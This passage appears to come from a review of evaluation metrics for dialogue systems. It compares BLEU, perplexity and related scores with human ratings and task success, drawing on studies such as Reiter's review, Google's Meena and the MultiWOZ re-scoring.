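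### Sentences written from dialogue acts

Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a system only has to put a given dialogue act into words, since that resembles translation, but they said this still needed to be tested. Shikhar Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba tested it in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, the most direct test of BLEU on task-oriented data.

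The study used two restaurant datasets. DSTC2 contains conversations between people and a dialogue system, with one reference per dialogue act. Restaurants has two human-written references per act. Raters saw five sentences for each of 20 acts drawn at random from each test set, consisting of the reference and the outputs of four generators. Eighteen people rated how appropriate each sentence was for its act, from 1 to 5. Seven were excluded because their agreement with the others was very low, leaving eleven.

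The table shows their results beside those of Liu and colleagues. METEOR is another overlap metric, but it also counts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word as matches.

| Dataset | BLEU-4, Spearman | BLEU-4, Pearson | METEOR, Spearman | Two halves of the raters, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Ubuntu | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| DSTC2 | −0.32 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
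| Restaurants | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the metrics correlate more strongly with human ratings on task-oriented data than in open chat. For BLEU, this holds for Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's. On DSTC2, sentences with higher BLEU scores tended to have lower ratings, and on Restaurants BLEU's rank correlation could easily be due to chance. METEOR correlated positively with ratings on both datasets, and the researchers recommend it over BLEU for task-oriented dialogue. On Twitter, however, METEOR did worse than BLEU.

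The researchers attribute BLEU's negative correlation to DSTC2's single reference. That can't be the whole explanation, because METEOR and ROUGE, two other overlap metrics, used the same reference and had correlations of about 0.29. The figures are also oddly uniform. All four versions of BLEU, from single words to sequences of four, scored −0.32, and five of the six other metrics scored between 0.29 and 0.30. A likely reason is that most sentences were tied or nearly tied, so a few of them, or the way each metric happened to order the ties, determined whether the correlation was positive or negative.

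Raters gave most sentences the top score of 5. One sentence in five was the reference, which has a BLEU score of 1 by construction. The generators also had very high BLEU scores. On the Restaurants dataset, the best had a BLEU-4 of 0.96, and a baseline that picked a random training sentence with the same act and slots got 0.72. Sharma and colleagues conclude that both datasets are too easy. A study in which nearly every sentence is good can't show whether a metric separates good sentences from bad ones, so its rank correlations are weak evidence either way.

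The study is also limited because raters saw a dialogue act and a sentence but not a customer's request, which a harder dataset would not change. If the act was inform(food = Chinese) and the customer had asked for Thai food, a sentence about Chinese restaurants would deserve a 5. The generators also copied slot values straight from the input, so they were unlikely to produce the wrong times and prices that BLEU overlooks.

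Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, ran a larger test of the same kind of system. They collected 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels from three generators, including Wen and colleagues' 2015 system, on three datasets. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 on three questions: whether it gave all the information in the dialogue act, whether a native speaker could have produced it, and how grammatical and fluent it was. The researchers compared the median ratings with scores from 21 automatic metrics.

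No metric correlated even moderately with human ratings of single sentences. For informativeness, the rating closest to slot accuracy, the best word-based metric in each combination of system and dataset had a Spearman correlation between 0.09 and 0.30. A plain word count did as well as any of them, reaching 0.33 in one combination, and random numbers reached 0.09. When used to predict which of two sentences for the same act people would prefer, or whether they would rate the two equally, the metrics were right 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

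Novikova and colleagues' data also suggest that adding references would not make BLEU agree better with human ratings. The metrics agreed best with the ratings on BAGEL, a dataset with two references per dialogue act, and less well on the two datasets that average more than five. Novikova and colleagues suggest that with many references, almost any sentence matches something in them. The crowd workers who write references also make mistakes, and a generator that reproduces a reference such as "Fifth Floor does not allow childs" gets a perfect score.

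BLEU and similar metrics were better at finding bad sentences than at ranking average and good ones. Among sentences that people rated as uninformative, word-based metrics correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.5, while among average and good sentences the correlation barely reached 0.2. When one generator produced "i but i but i but" and so on, both people and metrics gave the output the lowest marks. But for a hotel with internet access, the same generator wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". People gave this 6 out of 6, while the overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale because the wording differed from the reference, "the donatello has internet". People rated 79% of the sentences as good on informativeness and at most 7% as bad on any question, so most of the data lay in the range where the metrics correlated weakly with the ratings.

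The metrics matched human ratings better at the level of whole systems, and Novikova and colleagues describe them as reliable there, but the evidence is thin. Each of the three datasets had only two systems, so there were three comparisons. The overlap metrics agreed with human ratings of informativeness in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. On BAGEL, the developers of the system with more overlap had trained it to raise BLEU and ROUGE. People rated it higher than its rival for informativeness but lower for naturalness and quality, though none of these differences was significant.

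### Reiter's review

A single study's result can depend on its particular data, so it helps to look at many. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, used a review method from medicine. He fixed the search terms and inclusion criteria before collecting results, so that he could not choose studies to suit a conclusion. He searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology up to June 2017 and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings in 34 papers.

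Reiter also took a standard from medicine for how strong a correlation must be. Doctors sometimes judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of by how long patients live, but only if studies have shown that the amount of virus predicts survival. On the scale Reiter adapted, a correlation of 0.85 or more is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and anything lower is low. By this standard, all the BLEU correlations reported so far for dialogue are low.

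| Use of BLEU | What the surveyed studies found | Reiter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between versions of a translation system during development | System-level correlations mostly medium or high | Supported |
| Evaluating other kinds of text generator | Mostly low | Not supported |
| Evaluating a single text | Mostly low, in translation as well | Not supported |
| Showing in a publication that a method works | Results vary widely between similar studies | Not as the main evidence |

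BLEU's correlation with human ratings varies widely even on nearly the same task, which is the most troubling finding for anyone who wants to use it on a new one. Each year from 2007 to 2016, WMT measured BLEU's correlation with human rankings on news translated between English and German. From German into English, it ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. From English into German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. A change from Spearman's to Pearson's correlation in 2014 explains some of this variation, but the figures also vary widely within each period. A high correlation on one restaurant dataset is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will agree with human ratings on another.

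Reiter searched by title, so his review misses papers whose titles don't mention evaluation. He also left out later papers that colleagues sent him, including work by Novikova et al., because adding papers by hand would have undermined his method. He read those papers and found that they agreed with his conclusions.

### Outlier systems

System-level results vary so much partly because each study includes few systems, so one unusual system can change the result completely.

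Callison-Burch and colleagues found that one unusual entry hid a strong correlation between BLEU and human ratings in a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. People ranked the entry 1st, but it was 6th by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. Across the seven entries that the researchers plotted, BLEU had a correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings of how much meaning each translation kept. Without the unusual entry, the correlation was about 0.93. The remaining six entries came from the same type of statistical system, trained on the same data, and most of the systems had been tuned to raise BLEU.

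In one example, the reference said that Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling". The edited translation had "will not attend" and "interfering", so it lost matches, but both judges gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. A competing translation with about as many matches omitted any mention of the boycott, and the judges gave it 2 and 3.

The researchers then tested whether this would happen with a fully automatic system. They took Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, and trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each and found Systran much better than its BLEU score implied. A dialogue developer faces the same situation when comparing a template system, with sentences written by an engineer, to a neural generator that has learned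 to imitate the recorded agents, because BLEU gives higher scores to text that matches the agents' wording.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outliers can make a metric look better than it is. They re-analysed the 2019 WMT results for 22 systems that translated English into German. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without two systems that were far worse than the others. The correlation of another metric, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so it had only distinguished the two bad systems from the rest. For English into Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

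To avoid choosing outliers by eye, Mathur and colleagues define them with the median of the systems' human scores s:

MAD = 1.483 × median( |s − median(s)| )

They discard a system if its score is more than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median. They use medians because an extreme score would distort the mean and standard deviation, making the outlier harder to detect. Removing outliers does not always lower BLEU's correlation with human ratings. For Gujarati to English, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because BLEU had scored the outlier too high.

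They also warn against reading too much into correlations for small groups of good systems. From German into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems that people ranked 2nd to 5th and −1 for the top four, though the two groups share three systems. When systems are that close in quality, much of the correlation is noise.

Developers usually want to know whether a gain in BLEU means a better system. Mathur and colleagues checked this on 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU scores differed significantly by up to 3 points (on a 0 to 100 scale), human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. With a difference of 3 to 5 points, that was still true of about a quarter. When BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people preferred one of the systems in half of the pairs. Published papers typically report gains of 1 to 2 points. Mathur and colleagues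 recommend replacing BLEU with newer metrics for translation, supported by human evaluation. One of those metrics is chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters instead of words.

These figures describe translation, where BLEU has the best record. They are probably optimistic for dialogue.

### BLEU at the 2025 and 2026 translation conferences

WMT no longer relies on BLEU to rank translation systems, and no automatic metric decides its final ranking. The organisers published an early ranking based on automatic metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), but told participants that a human ranking would replace it because human evaluation is more reliable. They warned that some systems write many candidate translations and use an automatic metric to select one, which can raise their automatic scores by more than the improvement people would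 notice. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe the final evaluation, which used human annotators, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compares 48 evaluation methods across 16 language pairs, with BLEU as one of the baselines. Large language models prompted or trained to rate translations were the best at telling which system was better. On single passages, however, three baselines that need a reference, including chrF, did better than the language models and metrics trained on human ratings. This surprised the organisers, who want more analysis before they draw conclusions, and the test passages were unusually hard. But the result does show that comparing a text with a reference can still be useful, and that a newer metric isn't always better.

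Lavie and colleagues also describe a sensible supporting use of overlap. To save money, the organisers asked people to rate only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF between the translations. This use doesn't depend on a higher score being better. A dialogue team could similarly use BLEU to find the turns on which two versions of an assistant differ, and have people read those.

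In 2026, people still evaluate the systems in the main translation task (WMT, 2026). The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a paper on human evaluation "at scale" and another whose title describes small open models as competitive evaluators. Researchers are now trying to replace BLEU with language models, but they still compare these models with human ratings.

### Ratings and usefulness

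All of these studies treat human ratings as the truth. For a booking system, however, ratings are a substitute measure, as BLEU is, because what matters is whether the customer got the table. Volunteers and crowd workers who read a reply have no booking of their own and cannot check the restaurant's records, so they would probably rate "your table is booked for 7 pm" highly even if the system had booked nothing.

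Reiter found that only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text. That paper, a 2008 study by Anja Belz and Albert Gatt of phrases that identify an object, found only low or negative correlations. None of the 34 papers measured a system's effect on its real users.

Two good correlations in a row do not make up for this. Suppose BLEU has a correlation of r with people's ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of s with successful bookings. The correlation between BLEU and successful bookings can then be as low as

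r × s − √( (1 − r²) × (1 − s²) )

If the correlation between BLEU and ratings (r) and the correlation between ratings and bookings (s) are both 0.8, the correlation between BLEU and bookings could be as low as 0.28. If both are 0.7, the bottom of Reiter's medium band, it could be as low as −0.02. Both correlations could therefore meet the medical standard even if BLEU had no correlation with bookings. The actual correlation might be much higher, but only a study that records bookings could establish it.

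Reiter suggests that such data could come from companies that run language services online, which routinely give different users different versions and compare the results. If these companies published how well BLEU predicted those results, researchers would know in which settings they could trust BLEU. He recognises that the companies regard the data as confidential.

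## Studies that compare perplexity with human ratings

The weak correlations reported so far are for BLEU and similar metrics. The strongest evidence for perplexity comes from Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which reported that perplexity predicted people's ratings of the chatbot Meena almost perfectly.

### Google's Meena study

Meena is a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google trained it to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations, which amounts to training it to lower its perplexity.

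Crowd workers first judged whether each reply made sense in context, and were told to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, when someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about Roger Federer would be specific. The researchers averaged the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific replies to get a score called SSA (sensibleness and specificity average).

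The question about specificity keeps bland chatbots from scoring too well. To show why it is needed, the researchers wrote a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of the program's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

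The team used two tests to compare versions of Meena that differed in size, training time and network design. In the static test, each version replied to the same 1,477 conversations of one to three turns, and five workers judged each reply. In the interactive test, workers chatted with each version about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, judging its replies as they went. The team collected 100 such conversations per version. The paper plots the versions on a graph but does not state how many there were.

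A straight-line relation with perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in SSA in the static test and 93% in the interactive test (R² = 0.94 and 0.93). The corresponding Pearson correlations are about −0.97 and −0.96, negative because lower perplexity is better. On Reiter's scale, a correlation with a magnitude of 0.85 already counts as high.

The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, while people talking to each other scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues argue that a human-level score may be within reach if researchers can lower perplexity further, though they don't know whether the trend continues below 10.2.

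### Limits of the Meena result

The correlation covers only versions of Meena, all trained on the same data. A larger network that trains for longer usually gets better at both predicting text and holding a conversation, so perplexity was a good measure of progress on one model. The study does not show that perplexity can rank unrelated systems, because the calculation left out rival chatbots such as Mitsuku and Cleverbot, which both had an SSA of 56%.

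Every version also chose its replies by sampling 20 candidates and sending the most probable one. Changing this procedure altered SSA without altering perplexity. Sampling 20 candidates instead of one raised SSA in the static test by about 10 points, but replies made less sense with 400 candidates than with 20. Sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 74%. About a third of its conversations became repetitive towards the end, and a rule that removed repetitive candidates raised SSA to 79%. Together, the last two changes closed half of the 14-point gap to human conversation.

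Meena also had no task to complete. Most of the static conversations were about likes, hobbies, opinions and similar topics, and the researchers say they left out factual questions and basic arithmetic. Meena's raters were no better able to check whether a booking exists than those in the BLEU studies, and SSA could penalise a good reply. If a customer writes "Please cancel my booking" and the system cancels it and replies "Done", the reply is not specific, because it would fit many other requests.

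### Cases where perplexity and ratings disagree

A few months after Google's study, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) described three Facebook chatbots with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared two whole conversations and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. To test many settings cheaply, the researchers had each model talk to itself and collected about 140 judgments per comparison. They then tested the best settings in conversations with people.

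The models generated replies by beam search, which keeps several partial replies at each step and extends the most probable ones. Beam search tends to produce short replies, so the researchers tried setting a minimum reply length for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

| Minimum reply length | Share of workers' choices it won against no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
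| 40 tokens | 82% |

All of these systems use the same network, so they have the same perplexity. The difference persisted in conversations with people, where workers preferred the version with a minimum reply length of 20 tokens to Meena 75% of the time, while the version with no minimum tied with Meena at 50%. Someone booking a table might well prefer the shorter replies, so the 20-token minimum may be useful only for chat.

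The researchers also tested systems that retrieve a stored human reply and let the generator adapt it. For the smallest model, retrieval raised average perplexity on four chat datasets from 13.76 to 14.16. People still significantly preferred the retrieval version when replies had no minimum length, but its advantage largely disappeared when a minimum was set.

The largest model had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter model on the same four datasets (8.59 against 8.98), but workers preferred the smaller model by 56% to 44%. That difference is not significant with 140 judgments, and the two models did about equally well against Meena when workers chose which speaker sounded more human. The comparison therefore shows only that a 4% reduction in perplexity brought no visible improvement in conversation.

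Perplexity and human preferences did match when the change was larger. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more specific datasets, lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98, and workers significantly preferred the fine-tuned version.

An earlier contest had similar results. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which 23 teams built chatbots that played an assigned character. Crowd workers held 100 short conversations with each of six finalists and rated each conversation from 1 to 4 for how much they enjoyed it.

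| Finalist | Perplexity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | not reported | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | not reported | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | 1.6 |

Among the four finalists with a perplexity score, ranking by perplexity gives the same order as ranking by enjoyment, except that one adjacent pair is swapped. A random ordering would match at least this closely one time in six, and the organisers say they have too little data to measure the correlation.

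Hugging Face had by far the lowest perplexity in the contest but finished behind Lost in Conversation. The organisers reread the conversations and noticed that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Perplexity is computed on recorded human conversations, so it cannot show that a chatbot asks too many questions.

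### Fluent systems that lack diversity

Many papers have reported both low perplexity and good human ratings for what looks like one system. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 26 papers on text generation from a leading 2018 conference, 14 of which combined human evaluation with a measure of diversity, such as perplexity. Papers that used both perplexity and human ratings almost always calculated perplexity from the model's raw probabilities but collected ratings of text produced by beam search. Readers could conclude that one system was both diverse and fluent, when it was one or the other depending on how it selected words.

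To measure both qualities on the same system, Hashimoto and colleagues designed a score called HUSE. It measures how hard it is to tell a model's sentences from human ones. For each sentence, a simple classifier receives two numbers, the average of 20 crowd workers' ratings of how typical the sentence is and the model's own log-probability per word. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that it can only guess and 0 means that it is always right. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, and

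diversity = 1 + HUSE − quality

They tested a chat model trained on 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, and varied its temperature, a setting that makes probable words more probable when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that was six times as likely as another becomes about thirteen times as likely.

| Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
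| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

People rated the replies generated at a temperature of 0.7 as almost as typical as human ones, but at that temperature the model could no longer produce much of what people write. Papers usually compute perplexity at a temperature of 1, where people rated the replies much lower.

Loss of diversity matters less when a system books tables. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only one good output, and a customer doesn't mind if the system confirms every booking in the same words. But if researchers score one system and people rate another, the results would mislead a booking company as much as a chatbot developer.

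### Why the most predictable text is not the best

Researchers who use the perplexity of generated text as a measure of fluency assume that lower is better. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They computed the model's perplexity on its own text and on the human originals, and counted how often the text ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

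| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | not computed |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% | not computed |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | not applicable |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

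A perplexity of 1.48 means that the model gave the tokens in its beam-search text a geometric mean probability of about 0.68, compared with about 0.08 for human text. Human writers regularly choose words to which the model gives a low probability, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that they do so to avoid stating the obvious. Repetition widens the gap, because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again.

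Very high perplexity also indicated poor text. Sampling from all tokens lets in thousands of improbable ones, and the text drifted into nonsense, including an invented animal called an "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues' own method, nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Its perplexity was close to the human value and its HUSE was the highest. For generated text, the best perplexity is close to that of human text, and a lower value can be worse.

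The HUSE scores combine the model's probabilities with ratings from 20 people for each of 200 texts per method, so they measure diversity as well as quality. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens may have scored only 0.19 largely because it lacked diversity. The effect should also be weaker in a booking system, where the input limits what a sensible reply can contain. Holtzman and colleagues place goal-oriented dialogue between open-ended writing and tasks such as translation, where repetition is less of a problem.

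More recent models show the same pattern. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports perplexities for a handful of example texts, computed with a 13-billion-parameter model. A text made up of repetitions and a well-formed but very simple text had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. Text from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, tended to have higher perplexity because it was shorter and its vocabulary and sentence structure were more complex. Most current assistants are instruction-tuned, so a developer who ranks systems by the perplexity of their output may penalise the better assistant.

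### Long texts, instructions and further training

A booking assistant must remember what the customer said at the start of a conversation, and researchers who study long texts have tested whether perplexity reflects this ability. *Giraffe* (2023) compared perplexity with two tasks in which a model had to find answers in a long text. Perplexity rose sharply once the text exceeded the length a model could handle. Below that length, perplexity was less sensitive than one of the tasks to a decline in the model's use of the text, and it ranked the models differently from both tasks. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, found no correlation between perplexity and understanding of long texts. They suggest that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles nearby words. Gelberg and colleagues (2025), cited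 by Veličković and colleagues, found that models can keep a low perplexity even without access to the relevant information.

Perplexity agrees better with other measures when the models are closely related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* describes work that used several methods to extend the length of text LLaMA2-7B could handle. Across the resulting models, perplexity on government reports correlated significantly with results on long-text tasks. As with Meena, the models shared an origin, which may be why perplexity could rank them.

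Further training weakens the link between a model's early scores and its final quality. Developers usually measure progress by perplexity while pretraining a model on a large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They explain this by showing that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change. The study varies the amount of pretraining, not perplexity, but more pretraining normally lowers perplexity, so a developer who picked the model with the lower pretraining perplexity could end up with the worse assistant.

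There is less evidence that perplexity predicts how well a model follows instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) treats low average loss on recorded answers, which is equivalent to low perplexity, as a sign that a model follows instructions well. This link is an assumption of its method for choosing training data, so it isn't evidence for the claim. Tool use is even further removed from these tests, since a model that finds a fact in a long document may still send the wrong date to a booking tool.

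### What researchers still use perplexity for

Perplexity is still a standard way to monitor pretraining. Roller and colleagues plotted it during training and saw that the largest model reached a lower perplexity in fewer steps than the 2.7-billion-parameter one. It is also a quick check on fine-tuning that developers can run before they pay people to chat with the system. If perplexity on held-out examples of the new data does not fall, something has probably gone wrong.

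Perplexity can also be used to choose training data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* uses instruction-following difficulty, the ratio of a model's perplexity on an answer given the instruction to its perplexity on the answer alone. If these are 4 and 8, the ratio is 0.5 and the instruction helps the model a great deal. If they are 7.6 and 8, the ratio is 0.95 and the instruction hardly helps, which marks the example as difficult. Here perplexity describes the data, so it does not matter whether it also measures quality. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) similarly uses perplexity to check that test tasks are unfamiliar to pretrained models.

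The organisers of ConvAI2 used perplexity and two other automatic scores to choose seven of the 23 entries for human evaluation. They say that filtering the entries would otherwise have been very difficult. This approach can exclude a good system that scores badly.

Researchers still report perplexity as evidence of quality. *PsyAgent* (2026), which gives language models a psychological profile to act out, reports perplexity and BLEU-4 on the ConvAI2 data. With the profile, perplexity on the recorded replies fell for all four models, for example from 27.10 to 26.80 for Llama-3.1-8B. These drops are smaller than the 4% difference that gave Facebook's largest chatbot no advantage with human judges.

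### Perplexity and task success

Researchers who compared perplexity with human ratings asked people whether a chatbot made sense, whether its text was typical, or whether they would like to keep talking to it. None of them measured task success in task-oriented dialogue.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could compute each booking system's perplexity on human agents' recorded turns, give every system the same few hundred requests, and count the correct bookings. The result would largely depend on which systems they chose. Versions of one model trained for different lengths of time would probably produce a high correlation, as they did for Meena. A more demanding test would also include models from different families, compare them in bits per byte on the same text, and run each model with several decoding settings.

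## Re-scoring of published results on the MultiWOZ benchmark

Researchers who build task-oriented systems publish scores meant to capture task success, usually alongside BLEU and usually on the MultiWOZ dataset. In 2021, Tomáš Nekvinda and Ondřej Dušek rescored 13 published systems with a single program. Some scores changed so much that the published ones could not be compared with each other.

### The dataset and its three scores

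Paweł Budzianowski and colleagues released MultiWOZ in 2018. It contains 10,438 written conversations in which someone asks an assistant about restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals or the police. "WOZ" is short for Wizard of Oz, a method in which people play the part of the computer. According to *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), crowd workers read a conversation that others had begun and wrote its next turn.

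The workers who played the user followed written instructions. In one example, reproduced in *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (Mohapatra, Pandey and colleagues, 2020), the user had to find a Saturday train from Ely to Cambridge that arrived by 11:45, book it for eight people and get the reference number. The workers who played the assistant could search a database. In the example, the assistant found three trains, booked one and reported the fare and the reference number. About 70% of the conversations have more than one goal, such as a train and then a restaurant.

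Researchers set aside 1,000 conversations for testing. At each turn, the system reads the recorded conversation so far and writes its own reply in delexicalised form. Three scores are standard:

- BLEU compares the delexicalised replies with those of the human assistant.
- The inform rate is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers a suitable entity, such as a train that meets the user's requirements. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) describes the check: the scoring program searches the database with the system's own record of those requirements and compares the results with the correct ones.
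- The success rate is the percentage in which the system also supplies everything the user asked for, such as a phone number. Since the replies contain placeholders, the program looks for [phone] and not for an actual number.

### What the combined score assumes

Many papers add the three scores together, with a formula that Mohapatra and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi:

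combined = 0.5 × (inform + success) + BLEU

In March 2026, *ESAinsTOD* still called this a common overall metric. Adding the scores makes one point of BLEU equal to two points of success, or 20 of the 1,000 test conversations, and nothing in the formula ties this rate to what users want. A conversation in which the system offers the wrong train fails on both inform and success and lowers the total by 0.1 points, so a system could make up for ten such conversations with one more point of BLEU.

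The assumption changes the order of real systems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinTOD*, list the published scores of two of them:

| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTOD | 91.7 | 84.4 | 10.4 | 98.5 |
| OmniDialog | 92.2 | 79.3 | 18.6 | 104.3 |

AutoTOD supplied everything the user asked for in about 50 more conversations per thousand and was almost level on the inform rate, but its combined score is nearly six points lower because its wording is less like the crowd workers'. A company choosing a booking assistant would probably prefer AutoTOD. Two other systems that prompt a general language model, SGP-TOD and ProTOD, also have BLEU scores of about 9, while most systems in the table that learned from MultiWOZ's replies score between 15 and 22. The combined score therefore favours systems that have learned this dataset's phrasing.

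*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) leaves out BLEU because the paper is about task completion, and uses the average of the inform and success rates. This avoids weighting BLEU arbitrarily against the two rates, but the score's validity then depends entirely on how well they measure task completion.

### Thirteen systems under one program

Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, re-scored seven end-to-end systems, which work out the user's requirements themselves, and six systems that receive the correct requirements and only have to choose and word a reply. They found that research teams had prepared the data and calculated the three scores in different ways.

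One difference was delexicalisation, the replacement of specific values with placeholders. Some teams replace only values such as names and phone numbers, while others also replace the number of matches or the part of town. Suppose the human assistant wrote "i have 3 cheap guesthouses in the north of town" and the system writes "i have 5 cheap guesthouses in the south of town". If the number and the area stay in the text, the BLEU score is 0.35. If both become placeholders, the two sentences are identical and the score is 1.

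Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles of delexicalisation among the published systems. The choice of style changed BLEU by up to 2 points (on the 0 to 100 scale) and changed how the systems ranked. In Zhang and colleagues' table, BORT, KMc-ToD and GALAXY have published combined scores of 108.3, 109.3 and 110.4, close enough that a change of style could reverse their order.

The inform and success rates were no more stable. One system's inform rate fell from 76.3 in its own paper to 57.9 after re-scoring, a difference of 184 test conversations. Nekvinda and Dušek criticise the benchmark because its metrics are not fully specified and its database is too rigid. For example, if a search requires an exact match, a system that records a hotel's name without its "the" will find nothing, and the scoring program may count the conversation as a failure.

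Three of the re-scored systems also appear in Zhang and colleagues' table, which lists their re-scored figures under MultiWOZ 2.2, a corrected version of the data. The table below compares these figures with those in the systems' own papers.

| System | Published: inform, success, BLEU | Published combined | Re-scored: inform, success, BLEU | Re-scored combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.9, 74.9, 17.9 | 97.8 | 73.7, 65.4, 19.4 | 89.0 |
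| SOLOIST | 85.5, 72.9, 16.5 | 95.7 | 82.3, 72.4, 13.6 | 90.9 |
| UBAR | 95.4, 80.7, 17.0 | 105.1 | 83.4, 70.3, 17.6 | 94.4 |

Re-scoring changed the published ranking because the systems lost different amounts. UBAR lost 12 points of inform and SOLOIST only 3, and SOLOIST moved from two points behind MinTL to two points ahead. MinTL's published lead over SOLOIST came from how the systems were scored.

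Mohapatra and colleagues had met the same problem a year earlier. They wrote that differences in delexicalisation made direct comparison inaccurate, and used the original style for every system they trained. Their versions of SOLOIST and MinTL scored lower than the original papers reported. They attributed the drop to the delexicalisation style, though they also trained SOLOIST without its pretraining on other dialogues.

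Nekvinda and Dušek released their scoring program for later papers to use, but Zhang and colleagues still copied every earlier system's scores from its original paper. Their system, DarwinTOD, has a combined score of 120.6 on the first version of MultiWOZ, against 113.9 for the best earlier system. Some of that gap could come from differences in scoring, and the table doesn't show how much.

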